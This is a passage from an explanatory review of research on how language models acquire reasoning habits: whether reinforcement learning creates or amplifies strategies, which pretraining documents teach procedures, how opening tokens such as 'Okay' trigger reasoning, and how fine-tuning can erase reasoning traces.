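The base model did not necessarily already have 90.5% of the skill. A weak chess player who received a grandmaster's move every twenty-fifth turn would also play much better, because those moves could contain the knowledge the player lacked. The hybrids built by Venhoff and colleagues are less open to this objection, since a choice among 5 to 15 fixed directions can convey far less information than a choice of any word, but they also recovered less of the gap on hard problems.

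### Old strategies or new ones

More broadly, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They often study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which concluded that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies patterns from pre-training. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that such training "often sharpens solutions already accessible" to the base model.

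If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 50% adds 49 points to pass@1 but at most 8 points to pass@256. In the AIME experiment, the trained model solved nearly twice as many problems as the base model when each had one attempt, but only a third more when each had 16 (40% against 30%).

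Training can also make some useful approaches rarer. With 256 attempts per problem, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved 61.4% of the problems, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. Using borrowed tokens preserved more of the base model's variety, which helps when only one of the attempts has to succeed.

But pass@k can overstate or understate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model might eventually guess one without a valid solution. And a base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 97% of the time. If reinforcement learning then makes the solution common, it will seem to have created an ability that the base model already had.

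The way GRPO calculates its training signal favours amplification. For each attempt, it uses

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward can therefore make a solution more common only after the model has produced it by chance.

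This does not mean that reinforcement learning simply favours whatever the base model already found most likely. Zhang and colleagues tested that explanation with power sampling, which raises the probability of each response to the fourth power and rescales the results. If two responses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to about 84%. Power sampling added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, but reinforcement learning models scored roughly 10 points higher still. It gave no consistent improvement on AIME, partly because more of its responses ended in repetition or without an answer.

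Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards improved certain Qwen models. Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, so the gain presumably came from the models making more use of abilities they already had. Kou and colleagues cite this work as a sign that Qwen's improvement depends on behaviours present before reinforcement learning.

An apparent gain in reasoning may also come from learning how to respond to the prompt. The Qwen2.5-32B base solved 10.8% of MATH-500 with the template that Kou and colleagues used for Open-Reasoner-Zero, but 61% with the prompt that Venhoff and colleagues used. Most of the 80-point improvement in the first comparison could therefore come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

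Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models. All four reinforcement learning models in the hybrid experiment started from Qwen2.5, as did many of the models in the study of "wait". If Qwen's pre-training text contains an unusual amount of worked reasoning, reinforcement learning will have less to add, and it might appear to create more reasoning habits if the same experiments were run on another model family.

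Researchers on the other side of the dispute argue that most experiments are too short or use the wrong problems. ProRL, a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, claims that training for long enough produces strategies that the base model did not have. Other researchers make a similar claim about training on tasks that combine simpler skills.

The length of a run could matter. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 responses per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. A pattern that appeared once in 100,000 responses would turn up about 50 times even if its rate never changed, while a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss it. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model in the KL penalty every 400 steps. As calculated earlier for repeated rounds, this allows small increases to compound until a very rare pattern becomes common.

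A model can find new solutions by combining skills it already has. Suppose a problem needs five moves, and the base model makes each at the right moment 10% of the time. It will complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each rate to 80%, the model will succeed about one time in three. It has learned no new moves, only when to use them, but it can now solve a problem that the base model would fail in any realistic test. Whether this counts as a new strategy depends partly on the definition, and both sides of the debate could cite it as support.

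## Which training text teaches a way of solving problems

Rewarding correct answers can strengthen only the methods that a model already uses occasionally. Those methods, such as working in steps, checking or backtracking, probably come from its training text. To find which text teaches them, some researchers estimate which documents influenced a trained model's solutions, and others change the text and retrain the model.

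### Documents that show a procedure

A model that works out (7 − 4) × 7 may be recalling steps it has read, or it may be applying a method to new numbers. To find out which, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to rank 5 million pre-training documents by their effect on two models' answers. The models were versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which asked for a two-step calculation, the slope of a line or the solution of a simple equation.

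The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger model, which had more obscure questions. Answers to the reasoning questions appeared in these documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. However, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that ranked below the top 500.

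The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often showed a method. For slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and an exam question about the same formula. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. The layout of the steps accounted for some of this pattern, but the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning.

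The missing answers are weaker evidence against recall than they seem. So many documents state that 3 × 7 = 21 that no single one is likely to matter much, while few give the year a particular library opened. Yu and colleagues found that the same influence method, EK-FAC, missed more of the right documents when 50 of them taught one fact. The slope results avoid this problem because they depend on documents the method found.

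Ruis and colleagues also examined only 2.5 billion tokens of the pre-training text, so more influential documents may lie outside the sample. They think it unlikely that models learn simple arithmetic from documents rare enough to be missing from it. They left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers. The study is therefore better evidence of where a model learned to calculate a slope than of why it sets out its working in steps.

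Computer code was heavily over-represented among the influential documents. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of them as expected. But the same sources were also over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the models' answers, so some code may hinder mathematical reasoning.

Later attribution studies have mostly added detail to this picture. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data. Difficult problems in both mathematics and code most influenced mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks most influenced coding. This supports a link between code and mathematics in fine-tuning as well. When Lee and colleagues retrained a small arithmetic model without worked examples, it solved none of its test problems, which is causal evidence that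 demonstrations matter.

Other papers urge caution about using such rankings. *DebugLM* (2026), citing earlier work, warns that attribution becomes unstable when a model goes through several training stages with different data and goals. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that the documents with the most influence in the past need not be the best to train on next. A developer who wants a model to use a method more often still has to test whether adding the top-ranked documents has that effect.

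### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion weights. The models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 training steps each, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

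The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' working:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller ones;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely backtracked. But the two families differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the behaviours caused Qwen's faster improvement.

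To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen combinations of the behaviours, fine-tuned Llama on them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. When they contained an empty trace, or placeholder text as long as the real traces, Llama reached only 30–35%, so extra room to write was not enough.

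In another test, every example showed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well as it had after correct examples. A plausible explanation is that Llama learned how to search from the examples and later learned from the reward which searches succeed. An example might add 25 and 30, note that 55 is too high, and go back, before failing for some other reason. Those early steps are still worth copying, so the test doesn't show that a model can learn equally well from nonsense.

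After Llama was trained on examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer. Trial and error works well in Countdown, so training on another task might favour different behaviours.

The Countdown examples taught the behaviours on the same task used in the test, so Gandhi and colleagues tried more general text. Backtracking and verification were rare in the two collections of mathematical web pages they examined. From one of these, OpenWebMath, they selected one set of pages that showed the four behaviours and another that showed almost none. They used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both sets in the same format of question, thoughts and answer. They then trained Llama on one set or the other, each with 8.3 million tokens, before reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the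 first set but improved little after training on the second.

This is good evidence that a small amount of the right text can change what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about ordinary pre-training, because Llama was trained on this text in concentrated form just before the reinforcement learning. Pages with backtracking may also contain harder problems, and rewriting the pages would not remove that difference. The experiments covered one game, two small models and 250 training steps, so they don't show that a model must start with these behaviours in order to improve.

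### How an opening word can set off reasoning

A base model may be able to use a method but rarely begin a response in a way that leads to it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of a response and let the model write the rest. For the 7-billion-weight base version of Olmo 3, a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay", raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised it from 72% to 87%.

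The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. They collected the 20 most probable openings, used each one to sample 16 solutions to each of 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most.

An opening helps because a base model continues text in the style in which it began. Olmo 3's unaided responses show how much depends on the first token:

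| Opening | Share of responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a single new line | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

After a blank line, Olmo 3 nearly always wrote "Okay" and began to reason. After a single new line, it often wrote "Answer" and gave a short reply, or wrote "Problem" and described the task without solving it. Weighting each accuracy by its share of responses gives the overall accuracy of 41.5%. If the model always chose the blank line and nothing else changed, its accuracy would be about 72%. When the researchers supplied the blank line, its accuracy was 76.6%.

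Reinforcement learning seems to have made much the same change, raising the probability of the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65%. The base model solved 77.7% of the problems when it continued an opening written by the trained model, while the trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued an opening written by the base model. The opening therefore mattered far more than which model wrote the rest. This is a stronger result than Zhang and colleagues' result with "Alright" on harder problems.

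"Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training text. To find out why the word works, the researchers repeated mid-training with only 10 billion tokens on three versions of that text. They left the first unchanged. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. All three runs used the same starting checkpoint, data order and random seed.

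| Mid-training text | No supplied opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" becomes "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Question:" also becomes "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

When it had to start with "Chicken", a model trained on the original text invented a puzzle about chicken nuggets. After training on the edited text, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The edit had the same effect in a run with 100 billion tokens, where accuracy after "Chicken" was 76.9% with the edited text and 18.2% with the original. It also worked in SmolLM3, whose final training mix contained only 0.55% reasoning traces, although accuracy there was much lower.

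"Okay" still improved accuracy in the second version, probably because it had already done so before mid-training, but the model almost stopped choosing it. The third version broke the link by teaching the model that "Okay" introduces a new question. This is unusually direct evidence of where a habit comes from, because the researchers created the link with one edit and removed it with another.

An instruction's effect can depend on similar associations. A model trained on the original text solved 6% of the problems when given the instruction "Think duck duck goose". When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the resulting model solved 17% with that instruction and 15% with "Think step by step".

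The edits changed which word starts the reasoning but did not teach the mathematics. "Chicken" works only because the traces after it contain useful methods, which the model must have learned to follow from those traces or from earlier text. Response length doesn't explain the benefit, since some other openings produced responses twice as long with worse results.

Wang and colleagues found no such opening for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, perhaps because its training text paired reasoning with particular openings less often. The benefit of an opening also depends on the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 gained nothing from an opening with one prompt but 38 percentage points with another, so some of the benefit comes from avoiding a poor response format.

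### How much reasoning text to add, and when

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied an earlier stage of training. They trained models with 150 million weights on 10 billion tokens, mixing mathematical web pages with worked solutions in different proportions. They measured the models' loss on solutions to GSM8K problems. A lower loss means a model gives those solutions a higher probability.

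| Share of worked solutions | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The best share was about 20%, partly because the collection had too few different solutions. It held only 277 million tokens, so training a model on nothing else meant repeating it about 36 times. When the researchers made more of the collection available, the best share rose.

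They also analysed a simplified model that learns single facts and traces that combine them. If each trace has L steps and a fraction p of the facts appear in traces, the best weight for single facts is approximately

1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L × p

With p = 0.7, the weight is 54% for two-step traces and 60% for four-step traces. Longer traces therefore need more training on single facts, which the researchers found surprising. Their explanation is that longer traces teach more about combining facts but use more of the training budget, which makes broad coverage of the facts more important.

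One experiment varied when worked solutions were added to the training text, while keeping their total amount the same. The models' loss when predicting solutions was 1.744 if the solutions were included from the start, 1.771 if they were added 40% of the way through training, and 2.411 if they were added 80% of the way through. Starting later also concentrated the solutions in a shorter period, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from timing and how much from concentration. The experiment didn't measure any problem-solving habits or include reinforcement learning.

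Other controlled studies examine how text used early in training affects later stages. Huang and colleagues cite work by Akter and colleagues, who moved reasoning examples between pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Including the examples in pre-training brought benefits that adding them later could not fully replace. Huang and colleagues also cite the OctoThinker study, in which mathematics and long reasoning traces in mid-training improved both the base model and its later gains from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning study appears in the previous section, varied the composition and amount of pre-training text together, so the effect of composition is harder to isolate.

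These results agree with those from training Llama on the selected web pages, but as described, each study compares only two stages. To separate the effects of pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning, a researcher could train eight models, one for each combination of including or leaving out the relevant text or reward. The combinations matter because the effect of one stage can depend on another. Suppose a model checks its answers 2% of the time with neither mid-training traces nor reinforcement learning, 5% with reinforcement learning alone, 10% with the traces alone and 60% with both. Most of the habit would then come from the combination, and no calculation could divide that part fairly between the two stages.

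### How later fine-tuning can remove a habit

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open reasoning models on chemistry questions. The example responses gave an explanation and an answer but had no separate reasoning trace. They tried two formats, one with an empty space where the trace would be and one without that space. They then counted how often each model wrote a complete trace that was clearly separate from its answer.

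On new chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces in either format, while their accuracy rose to 50–57%. The valid-trace rate of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 also fell to 0% without the space, but was still 71% with it. Olmo 3's rate ended near 60%, mostly because it left traces unfinished.

The loss sometimes spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote valid traces for only 60% of problems after training with the empty space. It answered 98% of those problems correctly and 80% of all problems, so it must have answered about 53% of the rest correctly. The lost traces may have caused many of the errors, but the model may also have lost its trace more often on harder problems.

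In the format with an empty space, ordinary fine-tuning directly trains the model to leave that space blank. Excluding the space from the loss, a technique called masking, prevented much of the damage. With masking, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept high rates of valid traces on GSM8K and on coding problems, with little change in accuracy. The best remedy depends on the model, since training on traces written by GPT-5-mini kept the Llama model's rate near 100%, but Olmo 3's rate on GSM8K fell to 22%.

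A valid trace need not contain good reasoning, and a model without one may still work in steps inside its answer. The chemistry responses included explanations, so some of the reasoning may have moved there. Twist and colleagues tested small models on samples of 256 questions, which is enough to detect a fall to zero but not to estimate how common the problem is. If a finished model lacks a reasoning habit, developers therefore can't assume that its earlier training failed to teach it.

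### An example: checking an answer by substitution

Suppose a model solves 3x + 5 = 20, gets x = 5, and then writes 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 to check. To trace this habit, a researcher first needs to measure it. A program could give the model 1,000 equations and count the responses in which it substitutes its answer into the original equation. Counting phrases such as "let me check" would be as unreliable as counting "wait".

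The researcher could then run this test on the Olmo 3 checkpoints. If the rate were 2% after pre-training and 30% after mid-training, the habit would have grown during mid-training. Many kinds of mid-training text could still be the source, and pre-training might have made the habit easier to learn.

The researcher would look first at reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues found checking phrases in 97% of Olmo 3's responses that began with "Okay", but in only 5% of those that began with "To", which read more like a textbook. They counted checking in general, so the researcher would also need to search the traces for substitution. Even if most traces contained it, this would show only an association.

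Starting the pre-mid-training checkpoint's response with "Okay" would help show whether mid-training taught the model how to check or when to check. If the rate rose from 2% to 25%, the model could already check, and mid-training mainly made the right opening more likely. If the rate stayed at 2%, the model might lack the skill or need a different opening.

Influence functions could rank documents by their effect on the probability of the line 3 × 5 + 5 = 20. If the top documents substituted other numbers into other equations, that would suggest that the model had learned a procedure, as with the slope formula. But pages about solving equations might also rank highly just because they cover the same topic. The researcher could reduce this problem by looking for documents that influence the check much more than they influence the solution above it.

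Editing the data would provide stronger evidence. Following the "chicken" experiment, the researcher could replace every substitution in the mid-training traces with a different check, such as solving the equation a second time, and repeat mid-training. If the new model solved equations twice instead of substituting, the traces would have determined which check it used. If it still substituted, the habit might come from the unedited pre-training text. Even a clear result would apply only to this model and training recipe, since another model might have learned the same check from textbooks.

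Both versions could then go through the same reinforcement learning. If substitution returned in the edited model, the reward must have reinforced the occasional substitutions that the model still produced. Substitution could disappear from both models even if the traces had taught it, because a check earns a reward only when it catches a mistake, which rarely happens on easy equations. Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen stop writing out its checks late in training and try one combination after another.

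Later fine-tuning on answers without reasoning could also hide the habit. To test for this, the researcher could supply the start of a reasoning trace and see whether the model does the check again. If it does, it had kept the skill but stopped using it. Otherwise, it may have lost the skill, or the supplied text may no longer trigger it.

So far, these tests count checks but don't measure whether the checks catch errors. To test that, the researcher could give the model a solution that ends with the wrong answer, x = 6, and let it continue. A useful check would give 3 × 6 + 5 = 23 and lead the model to go back over its working. A model that had learned only what a check looks like might write 3 × 6 + 5 = 20 and carry on.
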